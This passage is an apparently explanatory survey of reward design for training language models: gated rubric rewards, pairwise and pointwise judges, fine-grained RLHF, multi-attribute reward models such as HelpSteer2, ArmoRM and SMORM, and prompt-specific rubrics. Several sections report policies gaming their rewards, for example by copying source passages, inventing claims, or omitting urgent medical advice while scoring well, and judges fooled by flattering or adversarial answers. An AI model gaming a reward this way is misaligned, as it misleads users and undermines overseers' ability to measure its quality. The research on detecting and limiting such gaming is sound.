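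A weighted sum alone would let a response make up for a wrong answer with good supporting detail. RLR3 prevents this with a mask, a multiplier that is either 0 or 1. The mask is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1, and the weighted sum is unchanged. A second mask sets the reward to 0 for faults such as endless repetition.

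Suppose the medical summary has two essential criteria weighted 3 each, the dose and the main warning, and two additional ones weighted 1 each, the trial's size and length. One summary gets the dose wrong and everything else right, for a sum of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Another gives the right dose and half of the warning but omits both trial details, for a sum of 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The summary with the wrong dose ranks higher under the plain sum. The mask, which is one form of a gate, reduces that summary's reward to 0 and leaves the other at 4.5.

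RLR3 stretches each criterion's scores within the group of responses to the same prompt before it applies the mask, so whether a response passes depends partly on the other responses in its group. The stretching helps the policy learn from small differences in score, such as between a transcription with one mistake and one with ten, which can both score above 0.9. But suppose the group's scores run from 0.90 to 1.00 on each of two essential criteria. Stretching turns a score of 0.95 into 0.75, so a response with 0.95 on both criteria counts as having two partly met essentials and gets a reward of 0, even though it is nearly perfect.

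### What RLR3 gained

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on each of three public datasets, once with plain verifiable rewards and once with RLR3, and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 73.5. On the ViRL dataset, training with plain verifiable rewards raised the average to 76.4, and RLR3 raised it to 77.7. The corresponding averages were 76.4 and 78.1 on OpenMMR, and 77.4 and 78.2 on DeepVision.

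The ordinary checks produced most of the improvement, and the rubrics added between 0.8 and 1.7 points. (Yu and colleagues write that the margin was smaller on OpenMMR than on the other two datasets, but in their results it was the largest.) For both methods, they report the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, so all the trained scores are somewhat inflated. RLR3 also differs from plain verifiable rewards in several ways, including the extra criteria, the judge and the mask, so the averages don't show how much of the gain came from giving each criterion a suitable scorer.

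An audit of the extractor and judge isolates that better. Yu and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary responses, wrote 1,000 bad ones (250 each of four kinds), and measured how often a bad response got credit it didn't deserve.

| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit: no final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 as designed | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
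| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Target visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

One of the bad responses answered a question about which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. It described the process at length and mentioned "the main heat exchange vessel", but never named the boiler. The extractor returned an empty string, which the program scored as 0. The judge gave full credit on the grounds that the description matched a boiler.

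Accuracy on ordinary responses would not have revealed this. The version without a checking program was slightly more accurate on them than RLR3 as designed, but it gave more undeserved credit to every kind of bad response. A developer who tests verifiers only on ordinary responses could easily pick the wrong one, and training will reinforce whatever earns undeserved credit.

The audit also shows the risk of relying too much on the program. Even as designed, RLR3 gave undeserved credit for 18% of the adversarial responses. The rate was 21.4% for extracted values and 13.7% for judged criteria, but the two figures cover different criteria, so they don't prove that judging is safer. Still, the program can only compare the value it receives. Some of the adversarial responses reasoned soundly and then chose the wrong answer, and an extractor may pick up the right answer from the reasoning.

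### Comparing for taste, checking for facts

An extractor can't score warmth, because a response contains no specific item for it to find. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, scores subjective qualities such as warmth by comparing two responses, and objective ones by checking each response separately.

A language model writes criteria by following a fixed text called the meta-rubric. Given two responses, the model lists how they differ, writes weighted criteria based on those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better). A formula outside the model takes the weighted average. Suppose the first response is a little warmer than the second (+1, with a weight of 3) but its advice is much harder to follow (−2, with a weight of 1). The weighted average is (3 − 2) / 4 = 0.25, a slight preference for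 the first response. The system then repeats the comparison with the order reversed and records "Same" if the two verdicts contradict each other.

During training, the system picks one of eight responses at random as an anchor and compares the other seven with it, which takes 7 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Each objective check scores +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and the system multiplies these scores by a constant γ and adds them to the preference score. If γ is small, a strong preference can outweigh a failed check. Two responses can differ by at most 4 in their preference scores, and failing a check instead of passing it lowers the total by 2γ, so γ must be above 2 to guarantee that a warmer summary with the wrong dose will not win.

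Comparison suits matters of taste because it doesn't need a shared scale. One nurse's 4 out of 5 for warmth may be another's 3, and the same nurse may mark more strictly in the afternoon, but both can say which of two summaries is warmer without agreeing on what a 4 means. Comparison suits facts less well because it ignores whether either summary matches the correct answer. If the right dose is 20 mg and two summaries say 40 mg and 200 mg, a comparison may reward the first for being closer, while an absolute check gives both 0.

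Jia and colleagues tested the parts of the system by removing them one at a time. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the preferred answers on four benchmarks. A dash means they reported no figure.

| Version | PPE (Chinese) | RewardBench v2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.3 | 90.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| Scores each response alone | 76.2 | 86.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
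| Doesn't list differences first | 80.6 | 88.9 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| Writes criteria from the request alone | 75.5 | 86.2 | – | – |
| Uses the first draft of the meta-rubric | 74.6 | 85.4 | – | – |

Comparison added 6.1 points on PPE, which consists of chatbot users' votes on requests that include creative writing and casual chat. It added only 0.7 on JudgeBench, which consists of questions with right answers in areas such as math and coding. These results are as expected if comparison mainly helps with taste. The 4.6-point gain on RewardBench v2, which leans toward objective tasks, fits that explanation less well. Going back to the first draft of the meta-rubric lowered scores more than removing comparison did, so the wording of the principles matters at least as much as the format.

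Jia and colleagues also trained a policy with each kind of reward. The policy averaged 68.4 on five benchmarks with a conventional scalar reward model, 69.4 with rubrics applied to one response at a time, and 71.3 with the full system. Most of the gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing rather than how well it writes. Without that benchmark, the full system's advantage over the scalar reward model shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.0. The full system also needs a lot of compute. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step.

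### The weakness of comparison

Other experiments suggest that comparison makes judges easier to distract. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of open-ended answers and rewrote the losing one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answer then won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers, but only 9% of the time when the judge scored each one separately.

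Tripathi and colleagues also gave judges pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, so the right verdict was a tie. Judges that scored the responses separately gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found something similar with GPT-4o-mini. The model's average scores for two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 on a 10-point scale, and when it had to choose a winner, it often chose differently if asked again.

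The formatting result is a good reason not to use comparison for anything a program can check. The result on open-ended answers is harder to interpret. A more confident tone may legitimately change which answer some readers consider better overall, but flattery should not. Separate scoring can also look more robust here than it is, because a judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely change its verdict but will also miss real differences in style. The judges were open models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

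For taste criteria, it makes sense to keep comparing responses but make ties easy. Jia and colleagues' rule of reversing the order allows ties without relying on the judge to declare them. Their system recorded "Same" for 20% of the PPE pairs but only 6% of the JudgeBench pairs. During training the share rose from about 30% to 45%, since responses from one policy tend to resemble each other. A judge that had to pick a winner every time would have turned many of those ties into arbitrary rewards.

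## Training reward models on separate kinds of feedback

A prompted language model can score many criteria, but its scores for warmth may not match those of the patients who will read the summary. A developer can instead ask people about each criterion and train a reward model on their answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to help. It traces reward hacking to compression: an evaluator that reduces truthfulness, tone and safety to one number gives some good and bad responses the same score, and training pushes the policy toward whichever kind is easier to produce. Separate feedback preserves more of these differences inside the reward model.

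### Marking errors where they occur

An earlier system trained separate reward models for different qualities but gave the policy one combined reward for the whole response. Fine-grained RLHF, which Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) described in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, also rewarded parts of a response.

Wu and colleagues tested the approach on ambiguous questions, such as who sang a song that several artists recorded. The policy, T5-large, received a question with some relevant passages and wrote an answer of a few sentences. It had about 770 million parameters, which was small even then. They first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then marked three kinds of error in its answers to other questions.

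| Kind of error | Text that gets a score | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A Bradley-Terry score | 0.3 |

The length of text each judgment covers in the table depends on what the workers could agree on. When two workers marked the same 300 answers, they rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Missing information can't be marked at a particular place in the text, so that judgment covers the whole answer.

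Each kind of error has its own reward model. During policy training, the reward for the token at position t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_j^k) · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log[P_θ(a_t | s_t) / P_init(a_t | s_t)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, k runs over the three reward models, and j runs over the pieces of text that model k scores. T_j^k is the position of the last token in piece j, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the policy receives each score R_k at the end of the piece it describes. The weight w_k comes from the table. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model by comparing the probabilities the two assign to token a_t, given the text so far.

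Suppose a medical summary begins "Take one tablet each morning, with food. Each tablet contains 40 mg." but each tablet actually contains 20 mg. Leaving out the drift penalty, the summary receives 0.3 at the comma, 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 at the end of the first sentence, and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 at the end of the second. An overall preference score would give it one number, at the last token. Wu and colleagues used PPO, which credits each token with the rewards that come at or after it, so the wrong dose counts against the text up to that point but not against later sentences. GRPO in its basic form would lose the information about where the error occurred, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

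Fine-grained RLHF therefore makes two changes at once, separating the criteria and locating the errors. An experiment on toxic text isolates the effect of location, since toxicity is the only criterion. After each sentence, a classifier scores the toxicity of the text so far, and the reward is the drop in that score since the previous sentence. If the scores after three sentences are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the rewards are −0.1, −0.4 and +0.1. These add up to −0.4, which apart from a constant equals a single reward based on the finished text, so the two methods differ only in when the model receives the reward.

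Changing only when the model received rewards made a large difference to toxicity. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt, took the worst toxicity score from each set, and averaged those scores across prompts. The starting model, GPT-2, scored 0.192. Training with one reward at the end lowered the score to 0.130, while training with a reward after each sentence lowered it to 0.081 and produced more fluent text by an automatic measure. Some of the improvement in question answering may therefore come from locating errors rather than from separating criteria.

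### How much the answers improved

On 200 test questions, workers compared the fine-grained policy's answers with those of a policy trained on overall preferences. They preferred the fine-grained policy's answer in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, with 45% ties. Excluding ties, that is 61 wins to 49. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time, so the advantage could easily be luck. Still, the fine-grained policy did at least as well as a policy trained directly on the kind of judgment the workers were making.

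The difference is clearer on the separate criteria. The fine-grained answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Wu and colleagues report that it also had fewer errors of the other two kinds. Training on overall preferences greatly reduced factual errors but made the answers more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent than the starting model's.

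The completeness model agreed with workers about which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, while the overall-preference model agreed with them about which answer was better only 57.2% of the time. This suggests that a narrow question is easier to learn from a few thousand examples, but it doesn't establish that completeness is the better reward, because the two figures measure different judgments. Workers also agreed with each other more on each kind of error than on overall preferences.

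Workers took about six minutes per question to give either kind of feedback. Separate feedback meant marking the errors in one answer, and the other kind meant comparing four answers in all six possible pairs. Writing a good answer from scratch would have taken about 15 minutes.

### Rewards that compete

Wu and colleagues then removed one reward model at a time and retrained the policy. The relevance and factuality columns show the share of text in which the reward models detected no error, and the completeness column shows the average score.

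| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. This almost tripled the completeness score, although few readers would want such answers. The completeness model was therefore easy to game when the relevance reward, which had limited this copying, was removed. Without the factuality reward, the policy gave short answers that were not based on the passages and contained made-up claims.

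The weights help explain why relevance affects length so much. Suppose the policy adds a true but irrelevant sentence with no comma. If the reward models score it correctly, the total reward changes by −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so the policy still gains by adding it. If the sentence has a comma, both parts count as irrelevant, and the change is −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1. Lowering the relevance weight to 0.2 would raise this second figure to +0.1, while raising the weight to 0.4 would lower it to −0.3.

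In the experiments, as in this arithmetic, setting the relevance weight meant choosing between shorter, more relevant answers and longer, more complete ones. When Wu and colleagues lowered that weight from 0.4 to 0.2 and kept the other two weights fixed, the mean length rose from 75 to 110 and the share of relevant text fell from 64% to 43%. The share of sentences without a factual error rose from 76% to 86%, and the completeness score rose from −0.23 to 0.24.

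The factuality model had a related gap, because Wu and colleagues didn't train it on sentences marked only as irrelevant, and workers didn't check irrelevant text for factual errors. Its scores for those sentences are therefore extrapolated from other kinds of text. Many of its mistakes were also on sentences that paraphrased the passages rather than copying them, which may have made copying a safer way to earn the reward.

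Competing rewards can make gaming harder, but they don't make any individual reward reliable. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image model that learned to pass a test for the requested objects by drawing them in simple scenes with little background. Adding a reward based on human preferences produced richer images and delayed such shortcuts, but they could still take over if training went on long enough.

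### Rating whole responses on several attributes

Another way to separate feedback is to ask people to rate a whole response on several attributes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents an Nvidia dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table gives each attribute's Cohen's kappa, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily, and its correlation with helpfulness.

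| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Agreement rose partly because the guidelines became clearer and partly because Wang, Dong and colleagues discarded about half of the annotations. For each response, they kept the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most, and removed the response if its helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. They acknowledge that such differences can reflect personal preference. This filtering suits ratings of correctness, but for tone it would remove many of the cases where people's tastes differ.

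Some of the low kappa values are also weak evidence about taste. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, so almost every response got a high rating. When ratings vary so little, kappa can be low even if raters mostly agree, as in the nurses' lopsided batch.

The correlation of 0.94 means that correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that once nearly all responses are coherent, factual accuracy largely determines how helpful they are. The halo effect could also produce this pattern. In either case, the five scores contain less information than five independent scores would.

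The reward model predicts all five ratings and learns by minimizing the squared error. To train a policy, Wang, Dong and colleagues combine three of them:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

They chose these weights because they best separated better from worse responses on RewardBench, a benchmark they also used to test the reward model. Since helpfulness and correctness nearly always move together, shifting weight from one to the other would change few rankings. A high weight on correctness didn't guarantee accurate answers. PPO training on this reward raised the policy's score on a chat benchmark from 7.96 to 8.13, but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.60 to 0.56. Wang, Dong and colleagues suspect the score fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test.

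Their argument for separate ratings is that a model with its own output for verbosity can learn to distinguish length from quality. But it may not learn this if the right answer is always longer, as in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs. Annotators would give those right answers high scores for both correctness and verbosity, so the correctness output could still predict its ratings perfectly from length alone. Separate ratings help if the data also include short right answers and long wrong ones. HelpSteer2 probably includes many of both, since verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness.

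In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a later Nvidia paper, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the additional attributes made the reward model more accurate. They released preferences between the same pairs of responses and trained several reward models on a common 70-billion-parameter base. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench. The "weighted" column shows results from a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that gives more weight to strong preferences.

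| Training | Standard | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 | – |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Preferences only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The four additional attributes didn't improve overall accuracy, although the 0.6-point difference is small. Combining ratings with preferences did help, likely in part because preferences capture differences too small for a five-point scale. In 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one response. A further adjustment to the model's weights raised the best result to 94.1.

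The most accurate model learned from two kinds of feedback but produced only one score. However, accuracy on RewardBench's fixed pairs doesn't measure how well any of the models would resist a policy trained to exploit them.

### Recombining nineteen scores

Fixed weights give each criterion the same importance for every prompt, but safety should count for much more in a question about mixing medicines than in one about geometry. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) let the weights depend on the prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM, works in four steps.

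1. It starts from an existing 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, whose internal features stay fixed. A linear layer learns to predict 19 ratings from those features, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The ratings come from eight datasets.
2. It corrects each rating for length by subtracting a multiple of the predicted verbosity. The multiple is just large enough to bring the rank correlation between the adjusted rating and verbosity to zero on a reference dataset.
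3. A small neural network, called the gating network, reads the prompt and returns 19 weights. None is negative, and they add up to 1.
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted ratings. The gating network learns its weights from overall preferences through the Bradley-Terry loss, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

The gating network reads only the prompt, so it cannot withhold credit from a response for failing a required criterion. It is therefore not a gate in the sense used for RLR3's mask.

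Suppose that, for a request to summarize a clinical trial, correctness has a weight of 0.4, helpfulness has a weight of 0.6, and the other ratings have a weight of zero. One summary scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for helpfulness, for a total of 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. Another gets the dose wrong and scores 0.3 for correctness and 0.95 for helpfulness, so it gets the higher total, 0.12 + 0.57 = 0.69. A developer who logs the parts can see that correctness contributed only 0.12 to that total, which a single score of 0.69 would not show.

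ArmoRM shows each rating and its weight. Other researchers can bypass the gating network and use the ratings directly. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) derives its training preferences from chosen mixtures of two of the 19 ratings, and its tests include three ratings not used in training.

ArmoRM doesn't show why a prompt gets particular weights. The gating network learns the weights from overall preferences, so if raters favored confident answers to medical questions, it could learn to emphasize whichever ratings go with confidence. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, illustrates the difficulty. The library can examine an ordinary reward model through one fixed direction in the internal features along which the score rises. ArmoRM's direction changes with the prompt, so the library either uses an average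 of the 19 directions as an approximation or analyzes them one by one.

The length correction can also hide length preferences, because a correlation of zero across a whole dataset could combine a preference for long answers to some prompts with a preference for short answers to others. The correction also removes justified length differences, such as when a summary is longer because it explains what to do about a missed dose.

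On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the model that supplied its features and 89.3 for an Nvidia model with 340 billion parameters. The gains over the model that supplied its features were largest on difficult chat responses (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3). But ArmoRM also learned from much more data, so the gains may not come only from its separate outputs. Zhang and colleagues count about 585,000 samples for its ratings and a million for its gating network. Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested ArmoRM only on fixed pairs of responses and did not train a policy against it.

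### Training both kinds of output together

ArmoRM's ratings can use only the features that the original reward model happened to learn. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a system for generating research questions, also keeps its language model fixed, but gives each objective a small transformer of its own instead of a linear layer. Zhang and colleagues, whose combined model has both a Bradley-Terry score and attribute scores, let the two kinds of feedback change the features as well. Their method, SMORM, minimizes

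L = −E[log σ(s(x, y_chosen) − s(x, y_rejected))] + E[Σ_k (a_k(x, y) − rating_k)²].

The score s and the attribute scores a_k are linear functions of the same features, and σ is the logistic function. E is the average over preference pairs in the first term and over rated responses in the second. The two datasets don't have to contain the same prompts or responses.

The earlier example of correct and longer answers shows why sharing features might reduce gaming. In that example, a model that represented length more strongly than correctness came to favor long wrong answers over short right ones. Ratings that include long wrong answers would push the model to represent correctness more strongly. If it came to represent both equally, it would still prefer a long wrong answer to a short right one half the time, so the problem would be smaller but far from solved.

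Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem in support. If the preference score and the attribute ratings are positively correlated overall, then for every response

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε,

where c and ε are constants that depend on the data and the features. A response can't get a very high preference score while its average attribute score is very low.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound:

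- It covers only the average. Correctness can fall by 2 points while verbosity rises by 2, leaving the average unchanged. With HelpSteer2's attributes, a plain average even treats verbosity as a merit, although the dataset's creators gave it no weight in their own reward.
- It compares two predictions by the same model. If a policy finds a response that fools both outputs, the inequality still holds.
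- The proof takes the features as given. It would also apply to a model with fixed features, so it can't explain why training them jointly helps.

According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the noise in estimates of the parameters that both outputs share, because the ratings add information about them. The theorem assumes that the two kinds of labels broadly agree.

The experiments give better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with PPO and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes it easy for a policy to exploit flaws in the reward model. They used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" measure of true quality. When the training prompts resembled the reward model's data, an ordinary reward model's scores kept rising while the gold score eventually fell. With SMORM, the gold score kept rising too. In GPT-4o's comparisons of answers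 to 500 prompts, the policy trained with SMORM beat one trained with the ordinary reward model 75.7% of the time. With about ten times as many preference pairs and a different set of ratings, the figure was 71.3%.

These policies used only SMORM's preference score. Averaging it with the attribute scores made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from training the reward model on separate ratings.

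In a harder test with prompts from a different dataset, Zhang and colleagues used only rated responses that already appeared among the preference pairs, so SMORM had additional labels but no additional responses. Its gold score still rose. They also trained separate preference and attribute models and averaged their scores. The averaged score worked fairly well with PPO. But when they generated many responses and kept the one with the highest reward, it did worse than the preference model alone, so a weak attribute model can make a combined reward worse.

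One limit of these experiments is that the policy had only 2 billion parameters. When Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the unfamiliar prompts, even the ordinary version showed no clear reward hacking, so SMORM achieved a higher gold score there but had no clear hacking to prevent. The gold scorer was also trained on overall preferences, so it could share their bias toward length. GPT-4o's judgments provide a partial check, but its instructions asked it to consider the level of detail.

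The main experiments also do not show how much the separate attributes matter. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues improved a preference model by first training it on helpfulness ratings alone. Testing a version of SMORM with only a helpfulness rating would show whether the other attributes add anything. SMORM appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 and has no known independent replication.

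*HARVE* (2026) keeps a single score and tries to make it harder to game without retraining. It finds directions in the reward model's features that correspond to presentation tricks and removes their influence on the score. Its experiments suggest that these tricks involve several directions, not just length. That fits a result from Zhang and colleagues, in which a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length still didn't prevent gaming.

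*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also trains one model on both ratings and preferences. One dataset may have ratings for correctness and verbosity while another has them only for safety, so the training loss leaves out missing ratings and developers don't have to invent them. The model also learns a probability distribution over the scores rather than one fixed value for each. If nurses were split evenly between rating warmth 1 and 4, the distribution could in principle show that split, whereas an ordinary model trained on squared error would predict 2.5.

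## Scoring open-ended answers with rubrics

A reward model with separate outputs scores every response on the same attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. But the facts a good answer needs depend on the question. For example, a summary of a blood-thinner trial should mention bleeding, while a summary of an eczema-cream trial probably doesn't need to. A prompt-specific rubric lists what a response to one prompt should contain or avoid. RLR3 uses rubrics of this kind for questions about images.

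### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the list into a reward with a normalized weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ_j w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ_j w_j.

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, w_j is the weight of item j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty items has the same maximum reward as a prompt with seven. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. A "pitfall" item has a weight of 0.9, and a response meets it by avoiding the mistake it describes.

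The table applies these weights to three versions of the medical summary.

| Item | Weight | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose as 20 mg once a day | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| States the main warning | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains what to do about a missed dose | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sounds warm | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids telling the reader to stop the drug without asking a doctor | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
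| Reward | | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 | 3.0 / 3.9 = 0.77 |

Summary B leaves out the main warning but still ties with A, because the missed-dose advice and the warm tone together are worth as much as the warning. Summary C contains dangerous advice but gets the highest score.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, instead uses the rule that Plesner and colleagues applied to health questions. Mistakes have negative weights, and the score is divided by the sum of the positive weights only. Under this rule, A and B would each score 0.67 and C would score 0.70. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored the same responses both ways and got higher scores when it gave credit for the absence of a mistake, because models avoid most of the listed mistakes. In the example, giving that credit would earn even a blank answer 0.9 / 3.9 = 0.23.

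For GRPO, the two methods are nearly equivalent. One method's scores equal the other's multiplied by a positive constant and shifted, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The exception is when scores can't go below zero. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes this floor in its open-source grading software. With the floor, two responses whose penalties outweigh their credit both get 0, even if one is much worse.

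A more practical danger is that a pitfall's wording may not match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues instructed their rubric-writing models to begin pitfalls with phrases like "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and give them negative weights, so a response meets the item by making the mistake. One of their medical examples follows this pattern. A science example also has a negative weight, but it says the answer "must not" make a certain assumption, so a response meets it by avoiding the mistake. A formula that treats both items alike will reward the wrong behavior in one of them. Gunjal and colleagues write that they phrased pitfalls positively for training, but anyone who reuses the released rubrics should check that each pitfall's wording matches its sign.

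### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, published the final version of the paper at ICLR 2026. They had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science prompts. Both models had a reference answer to work from, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 items. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using GPT-4o-mini to judge its 16 responses to each prompt.

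Gunjal and colleagues mainly compared their rubric-trained policy with one trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 rating, without a rubric. They report relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench scores answers with physicians' rubrics, so it favors policies that have learned to satisfy rubrics. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't have this problem.

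The plain rating is also a weak baseline, because its judge had no reference answer and the rubric writers did. A smaller experiment separates the effect of using a rubric from the effect of having a reference answer. In it, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received besides the response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
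| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric added 8.1 points when no reference answer was available and 4.2 points when one was, so writing out the criteria helps in both cases. But the paper's weakest rubric beat rating against a reference by only 0.3 points, a difference the paper describes as "significantly surpasses".

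The items in a rubric mattered more than their weights. Rubrics with only essential items scored 34.9%, against 37.2% for full rubrics. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because models are bad at guessing which mistakes a policy will make. Removing the labels that marked items as essential or optional raised the score to 38.8%. They also tried using one fixed list for every prompt, which covered whether the response was correct, complete, concise and useful. It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because a judge using it still has to work out what a correct answer would be.

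### Grading each item or the whole list

Gunjal and colleagues call the formula above explicit aggregation. The judge decides on each item independently, and the formula adds up the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response with the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall.

Implicit aggregation seems to have beaten explicit aggregation by only a small margin. Papernotes' summary of *Rubrics as Rewards* lists HealthBench scores of 31.2 for implicit and 29.7 for explicit aggregation, and GPQA-Diamond scores of 37.6 and 36.9. These figures need some caution, since the same list puts the plain rating at 25.5 on HealthBench, which implies a gain of 22%, while the paper reports "up to" 31%. The paper's figure may refer to one of the benchmark's separate axes.

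Even a small margin for the implicit judge weakens the case for keeping every criterion separate until a formula combines them. That judge combines the criteria by an unstated rule, as a human rater does, so its advantage over the plain rating must come from being given the criteria, not from scoring them separately.

A controlled experiment suggests why the private rule can be better than the sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with explicit aggregation. The model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician criteria, which ask whether the answer gets the main decision right for this patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model earned easy points while omitting or burying the urgent advice, much as summary B does. Scoring the list as a whole, with the criteria worded identically,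 recovered nearly 40% of the loss. A judge reading the whole list can decide that a missing warning ruins the summary. The model still ended well below its starting score on the physician criteria, so the implicit judge also missed a good deal.

Adding up scores for separate criteria can distort priorities even if every verdict is right. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that judges separate good from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge gives a summary 0.9 if it explains missed doses and 0.2 if it doesn't, but 0.6 if it sounds warm and 0.5 if it doesn't. With equal weights, explaining missed doses changes the reward seven times as much as sounding warm. Taste criteria are likely to count for too little, since judges tend to be less sure about them.

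On a taste task, however, separate judgments have beaten the single rating. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. A frozen copy of the starting model compared every pair of stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward for that criterion was the share of comparisons it won. A new criterion was added every 100 steps and given half the total weight. On a fiction benchmark, the model trained this way beat the starting model in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained on a single rating over the full rubric did so in 57.5%. Human readers preferred the stories of the model trained on separate judgments to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

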